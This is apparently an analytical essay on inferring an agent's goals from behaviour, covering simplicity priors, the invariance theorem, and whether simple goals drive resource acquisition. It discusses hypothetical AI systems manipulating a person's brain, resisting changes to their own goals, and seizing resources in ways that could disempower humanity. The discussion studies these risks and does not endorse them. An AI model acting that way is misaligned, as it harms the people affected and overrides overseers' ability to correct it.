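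But his hypothesis also requires the shortest program to contain a planner and a reward function that we would recognize. A commenter in the thread expected physics to have simple laws that don't depend on the initial state, but would be "astonished" if people had a reward in their heads that they were trying to maximize. Kokotajlo suspected that the simplest account of a person would have many parts, and that people would have to argue about which parts an AI system should respect and which it should improve on. He still thought simplicity might often be useful. Suppose someone claims to care about the poor but gives little, and does so conspicuously and to ineffective charities. We can explain this with concern for the poor and a long list of biases, or more simply with a wish to look generous. Many of us would accept the simpler explanation. By the same reasoning, though, we would conclude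 that the woman in the canteen wants cake, however much she regrets her lunches.

Another participant pointed out a limit of the analogy with physics. The history of the universe shows the same laws acting on a huge number of different states, so a false law would have many chances to fail. But when we watch one person, we see her planner applied to only one reward function. We never see what it would have done with another, which is where the four readings of her lunch differ.

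Someone else suggested using what people say. If the woman says "I wish I'd had the salad", that seems to be evidence against both the cake-lover and the creature without preferences. Armstrong replied that speaking is also behavior. The policy includes her complaint, and R_π gives her a point for making it. To treat the complaint as a report of her preferences, we have to assume that she is being honest and knows what she wants.

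### When equal predictions are not good enough

Armstrong gave a more direct answer to the comparison with physics in *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*. Consider a theory on which tiny invisible angels push every particle around exactly as general relativity predicts. It is less simple than general relativity, but no experiment will ever distinguish the two. The choice also makes no practical difference, since we would build the same bridges and satellites with either theory. Two theories of the woman's preferences can be just as impossible to tell apart, but a machine built to maximize her preferences would fill her fridge with cake under one theory and salad under the other.

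We might say that a man drinks coffee only because he can't wake up without it, and that he would really prefer to drink less. By the same reasoning, we could say that he really wants heroin and is making a mistake by not trying it, since he would seek it out once he had. Both explanations fit what he does now, but each implies that a different part of his behavior is irrational.

*Preferences as an (instinctive) stance* contrasts Dennett's intentional stance, whose purpose is prediction, with attributing preferences to someone in order to satisfy them. Any compatible pair will do for prediction, so Armstrong's result weakens the claim that an agent maximizes a simple utility function less than it might seem to. In the maze with the moved wall, the shortest program for the agent's policy may well be "take the shortest route to the northeast corner". The creature without preferences built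 from that policy contains the same program, so it also turns north at cell A. We can still use the simple goal to predict the agent in mazes we haven't seen, even if the agent doesn't "really" have it.

The pairs predict different behavior once the planner changes. Suppose the woman takes a course that makes people better at getting what they want. If she loves cake, she keeps eating it. If she wants to eat healthily or hates cake, she switches to salad. If she has no preferences, we can't say what she will do. The pairs can also differ in their predictions for any system whose planning improves over time, or whose reward function someone else copies and maximizes. In these cases, we need to know which of the fitting pairs is right.

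A machine that acts on inferred preferences might also change the person. Armstrong and Mindermann give manipulative advertising as a mild example, since an advertiser might treat purchases caused by the advertisement as evidence that people wanted the product. They show that a machine could have a reason to go much further. Suppose the woman is getting 40 points over the next 100 days, the most she can get. The machine could alter her brain so that she pursues some easily satisfied goal, which would earn 100 points by the new goal's standard and 39.8 by her original one. If the machine assigns a 1% probability to the new goal being what she truly wants after the change, the expected total is 0.01 × 100 + 0.99 × 39.8 ≈ 40.4, so altering her looks slightly better than leaving her alone. If she is less than perfectly rational, the machine can also gain by overriding her choices in favor of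 her own goals. Armstrong and Mindermann note that their formalism doesn't yet capture mental integrity or self-determination, which most people would appeal to here.

### Adding assumptions

People form similar judgments about each other's wants and failings, so Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that go beyond simplicity and don't come from observation. They call these normative assumptions and think a few might be enough to infer the rest from data. In his exchange with Kokotajlo, Armstrong said two bits of information would exclude the three degenerate pairs, but others nearly as bad would take their place. He thought that by the time we had excluded those too, we would have more or less written down the correct pair by hand.

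Armstrong (2020), in *Learning human preferences*, describes a more hopeful possibility. A few labeled examples, such as a case of anchoring marked as a bias, might be enough for a learning algorithm to make sense of psychology papers, encyclopedias and novels, which contain far more information about what people want. Without the labels, the algorithm would only learn that certain humans write certain papers.

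He also describes how this could fail. Anchoring is formally very similar to a taste, while racial bias and hindsight bias look quite different from anchoring and from each other. The moral preference for purity reuses part of the emotion of disgust. If the brain mixes biases and preferences like this, a few labels won't be enough to separate them, and the algorithm will make large errors in cases the labels don't cover. A more intelligent algorithm would have the same problem, just as it couldn't work out from intelligence alone how somebody wanted an ambiguous picture classified.

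Sammy Martin, who commented on the post, suggested comparing what people do with what they approve of. If the woman takes cake but approves when an assistant orders salad, the difference probably comes from a bias that affects her choice or her approval, but not both. The comparison adds useful information, but it assumes that biases differ more between actions and approval than preferences do. Martin expected that some labels would still be necessary.

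The most common assumption in inverse reinforcement learning is noisy rationality, the same exponential rule as in MEG but with β fixed at 1. This excludes the cake-hater, because better actions are always more likely. But if the woman takes cake on 19 days out of 20, the assumption implies that cake is worth ln 19 ≈ 2.9 units more to her than salad, even if all 19 choices were lapses. Some researchers have therefore modeled particular biases. Armstrong and Mindermann report that Owain Evans and colleagues inferred preferences together with short-sighted planning and with hyperbolic discounting, a tendency to give too much weight to immediate rewards.

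A more ambitious approach is to learn the planner from data. Armstrong and Mindermann called an early version of this a promising first try. It starts from a planner that is close to noisily rational and adjusts it to fit the behavior of a systematically irrational agent. Rohin Shah and colleagues published the work in 2019 as *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases for Reward Inference*. In one version, the algorithm is first given behavior on tasks where the reward is known. This provides examples of the same planner working with different rewards, which we lack when we watch a single person. In experiments with simulated agents, learning the planner could give better inferences than assuming the wrong bias, but the neural network used in place of an exact planner introduced errors that outweighed this benefit.

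Chan, Critch and Dragan found in *Human irrationality* (2021) that treating a systematically biased agent as noisily rational sometimes gave worse results than ignoring its behavior and keeping the prior. When the assumed planner had the correct bias, however, an irrational agent could reveal more about its reward than a rational one. In the canteen, for example, a perfectly rational woman takes cake whether she likes it slightly better or much better than salad. If we knew instead that she gave in to temptation only when she liked cake much better, the same choice would also tell us how strong her preference was.

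So it is important to know how accurate the model has to be. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* and a later paper on how sensitive such inferences are, Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate worked out how far behavior can depart from the standard models before the inferred reward goes seriously wrong. They concluded that very mild errors in the model can be enough. An assumption about the planner therefore gives us a definite answer about what the agent wants, but that answer can be very wrong even if the assumption is only slightly off.

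## Which description language decides what counts as simple

Armstrong and Mindermann admitted that their result fails in a language where the single symbol "0" stands for the correct planner-reward pair. The same trick works for any goal, because we can always choose a language that has a short word for it. Defenders of simplicity priors usually reply with the invariance theorem, which limits how much the length of the shortest description can differ between two languages.

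### The invariance theorem

A universal machine can run the programs of any other machine if it first reads a translator, a piece of code that makes it behave like the other machine. Let U and V be universal machines. Write K_U(s) for the length of the shortest program that outputs s on U, and K_U(V) for the length of the shortest translator that makes U behave like V. Then

K_U(s) ≤ K_U(V) + K_V(s).

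Müller, in *Stationary Algorithmic Probability*, gives a short proof:

1. Take the shortest translator x. When U reads x followed by any program, it does what V would do with that program.
2. Take the shortest program p that outputs s on V.
3. U outputs s when it reads x followed by p. Together these take K_U(V) + K_V(s) bits, so the shortest program for s on U can't be longer than that.

The proof also works with U and V swapped, so the two complexities of any s differ by at most the length of the longer translator.

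Switching machines can change the difference between two goals' lengths by at most K_U(V) + K_V(U), the combined length of the two translators. If one goal is shorter than the other by more than this on one machine, it is also shorter on the other machine.

A few thousand bits make little difference over a billion predictions. Solomonoff induction, which Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1964, predicts how a sequence will continue by averaging over all programs with a simplicity prior. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, explain that the number of wrong predictions the method makes about a computable sequence of bits is at most a fixed multiple of the sequence's Kolmogorov complexity. Changing the machine changes this limit only by a constant. However, Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, notes that for any two versions of the predictor, there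 are sequences on which their predictions never converge.

A goal is a single object, often with a short description. Naming a target cell in the 10-by-10 maze takes 6.6 bits, while a translator between two ordinary programming languages can take many thousands. Either of two goals could therefore be the shorter one, depending on the language, without violating the theorem.

Müller shows how much a string's probability can depend on the choice of universal machine. Let s be a string of a million coin tosses. An ordinary machine almost certainly has no short program for s, so it gives s a probability of about 2^−1,000,000. A second machine could output s if its input is "0" and pass everything after an initial "1" to the ordinary machine. This machine is also universal, but it gives s a probability of more than ½. If s describes a goal, using the second machine would make us more than half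 sure that an agent has that goal before we have seen the agent do anything.

### Two languages and two goals

Even less strange languages can differ on which utility function is simpler. Suppose an agent is making paperclips, and we want to know whether it wants to make as many as possible or only wants to make them until the end of 2030. Two languages, Plain and Dated, each have 16 words of 4 bits and write a date as a 16-bit number, which covers about 179 years. They share words such as "maximize", "plus", "until" and "after". Plain also has "paperclips", while Dated has "earlyclips", for paperclips made by the end of 2030, and "lateclips", for those made afterwards.

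| Goal | In Plain | In Dated |
|---|---|---|
| As many paperclips as possible | "maximize paperclips": 8 bits | "maximize earlyclips plus lateclips": 16 bits |
| Paperclips until the end of 2030 | "maximize paperclips until" and the date: 28 bits | "maximize earlyclips": 8 bits |
| Prior odds | 1,048,576 to 1 for the goal with no end date | 256 to 1 for the goal that ends in 2030 |

This is consistent with the invariance theorem. Defining Dated's two special words in Plain takes 56 bits, and defining "paperclips" in Dated takes 16, so the difference between the goals can change by up to 72 bits. Here it changes by 28.

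The odds also depend on whether we ask about one end date or all of them. Plain gives odds of a million to one against the agent stopping at the end of 2030. But it gives the same weight to each of 65,536 possible end dates, so the odds against the agent ever stopping are only 16 to 1.

If both goals recommend the same work until the end of 2030, watching the agent before then won't change the odds between them in either language, so two observers could record every paperclip for years and still disagree as much as they did at the start. Watching the agent on January 1, 2031 could settle the question.

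The philosopher Nelson Goodman made the same point about ordinary predictions with the invented word "grue". *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (2009) defines grue as green until 2020 and blue thereafter, and "bleen" as blue until 2020 and green thereafter. Every emerald examined before 2020 was both green and grue. In English, "all emeralds are green" is simpler than "all emeralds are grue". The reverse is true for someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen", because they would have to describe a green emerald as grue until 2020 and bleen afterwards. Now that 2020 has passed without emeralds turning blue, the puzzle needs a later date.

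### Beliefs that make an ideal agent behave badly

Leike and Hutter found that the choice of machine can matter even more for an agent that acts than for one that only predicts. They studied AIXI, a theoretical agent that starts with a simplicity prior over all computable environments and picks the plan with the highest expected reward. They proved that for any computable policy, some universal machine gives AIXI a prior that makes it stick to that policy in almost all circumstances.

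They call this a "dogmatic prior". It puts most of its weight on an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows the policy, but gives zero reward forever after any departure from it. Suppose rewards range from 0 to 1 and this environment has 99% of the weight. Departing from the policy is then worth at most about 0.01, so the agent follows the policy whenever it expects to earn more than that by doing so. It never learns that departing would go unpunished, because this environment and the normal one look identical until it departs. If the policy predicts only every third bit of a sequence correctly, the agent earns a third of the available reward, less than the half it could expect from tossing a coin.

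Their "indifference prior" makes all policies equally good for an agent with a lifetime of m steps. It uses a machine whose programs all begin with m bits that scramble the agent's actions, so the actions make no difference to what the agent expects when we average over these bits.

These priors concern environments, not goals, but they affect any prediction of behavior from a goal. Demski's proposal assumes that an agent's beliefs are simple as well as its utility function, so we also need to know which language is used to measure the simplicity of its beliefs. Leike and Hutter prove that if an agent has a finite lifetime, then for every policy there is a universal prior that makes it the only optimal one. Shah chose a utility function to fit the policy, whereas here the agent's goal is always reward and we choose its beliefs to fit the policy.

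We might try to exclude bad machines by requiring short translators to and from some standard machine. Leike and Hutter object that we would still have to choose the standard machine. Their figures also imply that the dogmatic machine can meet this requirement. If the threat has 99% of the weight, the dogmatic machine needs only about 7 extra bits to run the standard machine's programs. Translating in the other direction takes roughly as many bits as describing the standard machine and the policy, so both translators can be short if the policy is "do nothing".

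Exploration helps, because an agent that sometimes disobeys will find out that nothing terrible happens. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) recommends adding a method such as Thompson sampling, in which the agent draws a hypothesis at random according to its beliefs and acts as if it were true. But Leike and Hutter point out that exploring enough to guarantee good long-run results can require actions that the agent expects to be extremely damaging or dangerous. Observers of an agent can use a similar remedy by putting it in situations where the candidate goals would lead to different actions.

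### The search for a natural machine

Müller tried to remove the arbitrariness by letting the machines judge each other. The machine that outputs a million random bits on the input "0" can imitate the ordinary machine after reading a single "1". The ordinary machine needs about a million bits to imitate it in return. Müller's idea was that unnatural machines are hard to imitate, so we can find the natural ones as follows:

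1. Start with any universal machine and feed it random bits.
2. After each bit, treat the machine as a new one that has already read that bit. For example, the strange machine becomes the ordinary one after reading "1".
3. Continue this random walk, staying among universal machines, and record how often it visits each one.
4. Use the long-run frequencies as weights, and average the probability that each machine gives a string. The string's complexity is then minus the logarithm of this average.

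This approach fails because the long-run frequencies aren't stable. Müller constructed an endless chain of universal machines in which each imitates the next with a probability that rapidly approaches 1. A walk that starts at the beginning of the chain has at least a 28.87% chance of following it forever.

Stable frequencies exist for some smaller sets of machines, but somebody has to choose the set. Müller also proved that no set of this kind can be uniquely natural. If we rename the outputs of all its machines by some computable rule, we get another set with the same frequencies. His example is a box of gas, whose state we can describe as a string of bits by listing the particles' positions before their velocities or the other way around. A state that is simple in one format might be complex in the other. He concludes that every attempt to get rid of the constants must fail.

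In *Parsimonious Inference*, Duersch and Catanach (2021) show that a chosen set of languages has a unique prior consistent with their theory. They accept that this moves the subjectivity to the choice of languages rather than removing it. Under their approximate formula, the probability of moving from Plain to Dated is about 2⁻⁵⁶, and the probability of moving back is about 2⁻¹⁶. Plain therefore gets about 2⁴⁰, or a trillion, times as much weight as Dated.

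This matches the intuition that "earlyclips" is an odd word, but the method can't exclude "grue". Defining "grue" and "bleen" in English takes the same date and number of words as defining "green" and "blue" in Goodman's language. The translators are equally long, so the two languages get equal weight.

*Grounding Occam's Razor in a Formal Theory of Simplicity* (2020) objects that choosing the simplest machine starts a regress, since we would need a measure of simplicity to choose our measure of simplicity. It seems we can't find the right language just by comparing languages, so we also need some information about the agent whose goals we want to predict.

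### Four candidate languages

Richard Ngo wanted to know whether an advanced AI system would obey humans or fill the universe with tiny humans who say "good job". Which goal has the shorter description depends on the description language, and there are at least four serious candidates.

Fundamental physics is an attractive description language because it doesn't depend on any particular observer's interests, and Oesterheld's method for cellular automata comes close to using it. "Maximize the mass in this region" is short in this language. Both of Ngo's goals are very long, because we would have to say which arrangements of particles count as humans. Physics does help with end dates. Its laws have the same form in 2030 and 2031, so singling out the end of 2030 takes extra bits. Müller's gas shows that physics doesn't fix a format for descriptions, but the translator between his two formats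 is short, so this matters little when the goals differ by thousands of bits. To test whether an agent's goals are simple in physical terms, we could let a paperclip maker choose between a plastic paperclip and a lump of steel with the same mass as an ordinary paperclip. Most agents we can imagine building would probably choose the plastic paperclip, which suggests that physics is the wrong language for them.

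If agents learn what they value from experience, as *AGI will have learnt reward models* expects, the agent's own concepts are a better candidate for the description language. A concept that the agent already uses to predict the world adds few bits to the description of a goal. "Obey humans" might be short for an agent that has learned to recognize orders, and very long for one that has only ever played Go. But an agent that had seen a factory close at the end of every year might well have a concept like "earlyclips". We could look for a concept inside the agent, alter it, and see whether the agent's choices change accordingly. However, we need to know a lot about the agent before we can use this language, and the language changes as the agent learns.

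For a neural network, we could instead measure length in terms of its parameters. Sterkenburg reports that researchers regularly invoke Solomonoff induction to explain why deep learning works, and Duersch and Catanach assign description lengths to a network's architecture and to the prior over its parameters. Listing all the parameters doesn't help us compare goals, because the list is equally long whichever goal the network pursues. A better measure follows Müller's definition of a string's probability as the chance that a machine produces it from random input. If one random setting of the parameters in 1,024 makes the network pursue some goal, we count that goal as 10 bits long. Training doesn't pick settings at random, so this is only an approximation. We can check it by training many networks on tasks where two goals earn the same reward, then counting how many networks pursue each goal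 when the two conflict.

The last candidate is human language. Gilboa and Schmeidler (2010) accept in *Simplicity and likelihood* that simplicity depends on language, but observe that people agree about it surprisingly often. For example, most people would call a theory with fewer parameters simpler. In English, "obey humans" is much shorter than the goal about tiny humans, but it is short because the listener already knows what humans are, what counts as an order, and roughly what to do when two people give conflicting orders. A machine without this knowledge would need a longer description. We can test whether people agree by asking them to rank goals by simplicity, but we would also have to check whether their rankings predict what machines do.

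The best language for predicting an agent seems to be the one that gives short descriptions to the goals that the process that produced the agent was likely to give it. For a trained network, this favors describing goals in terms of its parameters or learned concepts rather than in physics or English. The choice of language is therefore partly an empirical question, which we can answer only as far as we understand the training process.

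### Whether a system is an agent at all

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that we have to make several choices before we can even ask what an agent wants. They start from a common definition on which an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its behavior to pursue that goal. In their view, each condition depends on a choice that the system itself doesn't settle:

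- The boundary of a person with a stick may include the stick. The boundary of a learning program may include its whole neural network or only the last few layers.
- Whether the system causes its own actions can depend on which variables we put in our causal model.
- We can describe a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees as wanting 20 degrees, and a rock as wanting to roll downhill. We need some further principle to exclude these goals, and a preference for simplicity is one of those they mention.
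- A policy that responds differently to different inputs is adaptive if any change in output counts, but not if we regard the policy as one fixed rule.

They call the four choices together a "reference frame", and conclude that a system is an agent only relative to such a frame.

Description length also depends on where we draw the boundary between agent and environment. If the agent is a whole maze robot, its policy includes its route-finding program. If we treat that program as part of the environment, the policy may be a rule like "go where the route-finder points", which takes only a few bits to describe. The same question arises for a language model that can call a calculator or a search engine.

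Abel and colleagues say that their argument is philosophical and that they haven't formally proved it or defined a frame mathematically. They also call the choices arbitrary, which seems too strong, because they suggest that we might choose frames by how well they help us predict and explain. By that standard, the frame that gives a rock the goal of rolling downhill is a poor one. Speed also depends on a frame of reference, but physicists can convert speeds from one frame to another. The invariance theorem allows a rough conversion of this kind for description lengths, but nobody has a similar rule for boundaries or causal variables.

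### Replies from defenders of simplicity

*A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) describes the Turing machine as allowing an essentially objective measure of simplicity, though it acknowledges that there are infinitely many universal machines. The best support for this view is that if the translators between two languages total 50,000 bits, any two goals whose lengths differ by more than that will have the same order of length in both languages. The trivial utility function of a typical policy with a billion decision points takes about a billion bits, so no ordinary programming language makes it shorter than "always press left". A simplicity prior can therefore exclude most trivial utility functions without settling which ordinary language to use. But Ngo's two goals, or a goal with and without an end date, might differ by only a few dozen bits, so the choice of language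 could change which one is simpler.

*Realism about the external world* (2026) goes further and counts a claim as a prediction of its theory only if it holds for every universal machine. Some comparisons between families of goals can meet this standard, but comparisons between two particular goals cannot, because a machine like Müller's can give either goal the shorter description. The description length of "make exactly n paperclips" grows roughly with the logarithm of n, while that of the trivial utility functions of most policies with n decision points grows in proportion to n. These trivial functions therefore have longer descriptions on every universal machine once n is large enough, though the threshold depends on the machine. The bounds in theorems about simplicity priors and power-seeking depend on the machine in the same way.

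Defenders also point out that statisticians make a similar choice all the time. Gilboa and Schmeidler show why it may be hard to avoid. They imagine someone who ranks theories by plausibility for every possible set of data, and they place three main requirements on the rankings. The rankings must be complete and transitive. Evidence must add up case by case, however we divide the data into batches. And if some data favor one theory, enough repetitions of those data must eventually put that theory ahead. With two technical conditions, it follows that the person ranks each theory by

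a constant for the theory + the log-likelihood of the data.

The requirements don't determine the constant, which could be minus the theory's description length or a penalty for the number of parameters, but they do ensure that enough data can overcome it.

That reassurance depends on having data that favor one theory over another. One of the technical conditions is that for any small set of theories, and any ranking of them, some further data would produce that ranking. The readings of the woman in the canteen don't meet this condition, because they all predict the same behavior. Collecting more data, which lets a statistician correct for a poor code, therefore can't help someone choose between those readings.

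Some statisticians have doubts about the choice of code even where data are plentiful. Under the minimum description length principle, we pick the model that gives the shortest combined description of the model and the data. The statistician Cosma Shalizi, in *The Minimum Description Length Principle (MDL)*, finds the idea appealing but worries about how to choose a code for the models. He also isn't sure that the method does much better in practice than other penalties for complexity, or sometimes even than choosing the model that fits best.

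Solomonoff induction isn't computable, so using it requires an approximation. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) argues that no computable approximation behaves the same way in the long run. Defenders who rely on a computable approximation therefore have no guarantee that differences between languages fade with enough data.

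## Whether simple goals are open-ended and call for resources

We may be able to predict some of what an agent will do without knowing which short utility function it has. Instrumental convergence is the claim that the same means, such as survival and resources, are useful for many different goals. Arbital's *Instrumental convergence*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, describes travelers who find a structure of metal pipes and superconducting cables on a distant planet. The travelers can't tell whether the builders wanted cars or computers, but they can guess that somebody built the structure on purpose, because moving energy efficiently helps with almost any goal.

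If nearly all simple goals call for more and more resources, a simplicity prior on utility functions makes a definite prediction, and an alarming one for anyone else who uses those resources. It helps to separate three properties that a goal can have:

- unbounded: its utility has no upper limit;
- insatiable: more resources can always raise its expected utility;
- competitive: pursuing it takes resources from others.

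### Bounded goals that can use everything

A goal can be insatiable even though its utility is bounded. Suppose an agent gets utility 1 if a button stays pressed forever and 0 otherwise, and each guard station it builds halves the chance that the button will ever come up. With n stations, its expected utility is 1 − 2⁻ⁿ. The tenth station adds about 0.001 and the thirtieth about a billionth, but every station adds something, so the agent never has enough. Arbital uses a similar example, with stars in place of guard stations. According to Arbital, an agent will use every joule of energy it can get if, for every plan, there is a better plan that uses one more joule.

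A goal can also be unbounded without giving an agent a reason to keep acquiring resources. If an agent scores a point for each head that a fair coin shows before the first tail, its score has no upper limit, but more energy won't help it score higher unless it can tamper with the coin.

Whether a goal brings an agent into competition with others depends partly on the surroundings. Two travelers who each want one cup of water are in conflict if there is only one cup. An agent that could use any amount of starlight competes with nobody if no one else can reach the star. Goals that look compatible can also conflict, as in an example from *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Grace, 2022) where one person wants all things to be red and another wants all things to be cubes. Everything could be a red cube, but the two people are probably at odds if there isn't enough energy for both projects.

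### What a limit costs

The description of a goal with a limit has to include the limit. In the language Plain from the earlier paperclip example, each word takes 4 bits, so "maximize paperclips" takes 8 bits. Suppose Plain also has one word for each kind of limit in the table.

| Limit | Word | Number | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop on a given date | 4 bits | 16 bits | 20 bits |
| Stay within a kilometer of a given point on Earth | 4 bits | 29 bits | 33 bits |
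| Count paperclips only up to a given number | 4 bits | 16 bits | 20 bits |

A goal with all three limits takes 81 bits. The goal with no limits is therefore about 10²² (2⁷³) times as probable as any particular goal with all three.

A limit on side effects would probably add more complexity, because it needs definitions as well as numbers. We would have to specify which changes count, what the world would have been like without the agent, and how bad each change is. According to Arbital, an agent might acquire only the resources it needs if its utility function penalizes side effects and its task takes a limited effort in a limited region. But Arbital predicts that most utility functions in a simple language will lack this combination, so people would have to build such an agent deliberately.

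The figure of 10²² makes the argument look stronger than it is, because it compares the unlimited goal with only one specific set of limits. If we add up the weights for all possible numbers, as with the end dates earlier, only the 4-bit word for each limit still lowers the weight. Goals with at least one of the three limits together have about a fifth of the unlimited goal's weight. If Plain had twelve kinds of limit, goals with limits would together be slightly more probable than the goal without any.

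Some limits don't make a goal satiable. An agent that wants only 60,000 paperclips has a bounded utility, but it could always use extra resources to guard them or count them again. A goal with an end date a century away still leaves the agent plenty of time to acquire resources.

Arbital also proposes a rough test for convergence. We take all programs between 20 and 1,000 bits long, keep those that work as bounded and tractable utility functions, and ask whether at least 90% of them intuitively seem to recommend a given strategy. Before filtering, half of the programs are exactly 1,000 bits long and 99.9% are longer than 990 bits, so the test mostly covers long functions. It approximates a simplicity prior only if programs can have meaningless bits after they end, which gives shorter functions more copies.

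### Ngo's argument from compression

A simplicity prior tells an observer what to expect, but it doesn't explain why an agent would have a simple goal. In 2024 Richard Ngo, who had argued with Demski about utility theory, described a process that might push agents toward the simplest goals. He offered it as a reconstruction of Yudkowsky's ideas and did not claim to endorse it. The argument has three steps:

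1. Intelligence is the ability to find and use patterns, so agents must compress their representations of the world as they become more intelligent.
2. The simplest goals are those that an agent can evaluate by adding up the values of many separate parts over a very large region.
3. If compression continues, an agent's goals will come to resemble "squiggle maximization", which means filling the universe with some small pattern that is meaningless to people.

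Counting squiggles is simple because the agent can check each place separately and add up the results. "Equally many squiggles on every planet" is more complicated because the agent has to compare places. Ngo also argued that small regions are often harder to define than large ones. An agent that wanted squiggles only in one room would have to decide whether the doorway counts, and the concept of a room depends on human customs. Our lightcone, everything that a light signal from here could reach, has a much clearer definition. So the simplest limits on place may leave an agent with the most to do.

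In an earlier version of the argument, Ngo claimed that the simplest goals are unbounded. He revised the claim after Scott Garrabrant pointed out that unbounded utility functions violate conditions of rationality. For example, some lotteries with infinitely many outcomes would have infinite expected utility, which conflicts with the continuity axiom. The revision doesn't weaken the argument much, since a bounded goal can still be insatiable.

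Ngo's main example of goals becoming simpler comes from moral philosophy. Some utilitarians value a list of different goods, others value the satisfaction of preferences, and others value only pleasure. The most extreme of this last group would fill the universe with whatever arrangement of matter produces the most pleasure. This simple goal leaves out almost everything else people care about. But most people who think about ethics don't go this far, so the example also suggests that minds can value simplicity without ending up with the simplest goal.

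One commenter gave a reason to expect small squiggles. If each squiggle scores a point, the agent scores most by making each one as small as it can be and still count. But the commenter thought the danger depended only on the result being worthless to us, not on the goal being small or simple. They guessed very roughly that one in four uncontrolled superintelligences would use most of their resources to make tiny squiggles, and said they wouldn't be shocked if AI goals were far more complicated than human ones.

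### Whether compressing a goal changes it

Ngo examined several objections in a sequel. Compressed knowledge can be slow to use, so nobody derives chemistry from particle physics each time they need it. A park ranger who learns about evolution could in theory forget many facts about her animals and work them out again, but remembering them is more useful. The theory helps her connect the facts and predict new ones. Ngo therefore replaced the claim about compression with a weaker one, that more intelligent agents tend to organize what they know around a few simple principles.

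Someone might object that this applies to beliefs but not to goals, since goals don't have to fit the world. Ngo replied that there is no sharp line between beliefs and goals, and that an agent with many conflicting goals will struggle to act coherently. An agent that pursues its goals hard will also keep finding cases its concepts don't cover. If it decides each case arbitrarily, its goals will become very complicated, so it has a reason to look for general principles.

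Ngo was more impressed by the objection that AI systems will resist changes to their goals. An agent that wants to protect forests has a reason not to become an agent that wants squiggles, even if squiggles are simpler, because the change would be worse for the forests. This reason doesn't disappear as the agent becomes more intelligent. He thought the objection counted mainly against squiggle maximization, and less against other goals that people wouldn't want an AI system to have.

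The commenter sunwillrise objected that describing a goal more briefly doesn't necessarily make the goal simpler. Suppose a machine's goal is to pick 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10 from the numbers 1 to 10. If it learns the concept of an even number, it can store that goal in fewer bits, but it still accepts the same five numbers.

Ngo answered that people don't keep some goals when their concepts change. Someone who wants to reach the edge of the earth, and then learns that the earth is round, could keep that exact goal only by keeping a complicated description of a flat earth. She is more likely to replace the goal with one that is simple in her new view of the world, such as going into space, reaching the poles, or exploring places no one has been.

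Sunwillrise seems to be right about concepts that survive, and Ngo about those that don't. But Ngo's examples don't show that the new goal will be insatiable. A person can finish reaching the poles or going into space, but could push back frontiers forever. We would need a separate reason to expect agents to choose open-ended replacements.

Another commenter, rif a. sauros, accepted that a more intelligent agent might describe any given goal more briefly, but pointed out that it can also have goals a simpler mind couldn't represent. A dog's goals seem more complex than a paramecium's, and a great mathematician may want to prove theorems that most people can't understand. A third critic distinguished the function that turns observations into concepts from the one that turns concepts into utilities, and noted that compressing the first doesn't guarantee that the combination of the two will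 be simple.

### Short goals that need little

Even if agents ended up with the simplest goals, those goals might not be open-ended. "Do nothing" is about as short as a goal can be, and "twitch", "stop as soon as possible" and "reach this state once" aren't much longer.

A common reply is that these aren't goals about outcomes. In a discussion between Ngo and Alex Turner, a researcher who has proved theorems about power-seeking, a commenter considered an agent whose utility is minus the badness of the sins it commits. This function is short if the language already has a definition of sin. But the commenter thought it made sense to exclude such functions, because we want to pick out the behavior of choosing actions for their expected consequences.

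The reply deals with "do nothing", but "reach this state once" describes an outcome just as much as "make paperclips" does. "Stop as soon as possible" can also describe an outcome, in which the machine is off.

Some goals about actions are insatiable, too. Suppose a robot's battery lasts ten steps. If its goal is to twitch at every step and do nothing else, it twitches ten times and runs out of power. If its goal is to twitch as many times as possible, it should use some of those steps to reach a charger. After that, a power station, a supply of spare parts, and guards to protect them would help it keep twitching.

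The table gives judgments on eight short goals. These judgments assume a capable agent that can't be certain of success in advance but knows when it has succeeded. They also assume that other people are using the resources nearby.

| Goal | About | Unbounded | Insatiable | Competitive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make as many paperclips as possible | Outcomes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Make everything red | Outcomes | No | Yes | Yes |
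| Keep this button pressed forever | Outcomes | No | Yes | Yes, for smaller and smaller gains |
| Reach the northeast corner once | Outcomes | No | Only until it gets there | Only if someone is in the way |
| Be switched off as soon as possible | Outcomes | No | Only while it can't reach the switch | Only if someone keeps it running |
| Twitch as many times as possible | Actions | Yes | Yes | Yes |
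| Twitch at every step and do nothing else | Actions | No | No | No |
| Do nothing | Actions | No | No | No |

Only two of the eight goals are unbounded, but four are insatiable, and the same four are competitive without any special circumstances. If we keep only the goals about outcomes, three of the five are insatiable. The eight aren't a random sample, so these fractions don't measure how common insatiable goals are. But the examples show that restricting utility to outcomes keeps some modest goals and excludes at least one insatiable goal.

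The insatiable goals are all either to maximize something or to make a condition hold everywhere or forever. Simplicity doesn't favor goals of this form over goals that an agent can finish. If Plain had a word for "make one", then "make one paperclip" would take 8 bits, the same as "maximize paperclips". About half of the argument still holds. If a goal is to maximize something, a simplicity prior makes any particular limit on the amount improbable. But the argument also has to assume that an agent's goal will have this form.

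Grace adds that many goals are too short-term to call for many resources. Someone who mainly wants to win the timed chess game she is playing shouldn't spend the game acquiring resources to invest in better chess. A time limit like this can also be simple to describe, because an agent that already has the concept of the current game doesn't need to specify a date.

Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, doesn't expect robots that only want to twitch, because AI systems probably start out caring about ordinary things such as money, points and clicks, and their preferences will stay close to those. This argument doesn't depend on simplicity, since it would be just as strong if twitching were the simplest goal.

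### From using resources to taking them

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims: that power would help to achieve a wide range of goals, that a wide range of agents will pursue it, and that they will pursue it far enough to permanently disempower humanity. Money would help Thorstad achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the rule of law and other people's welfare. He therefore wants an argument that AI systems would care so little about the consequences that they would be willing to disempower humanity to gain power.

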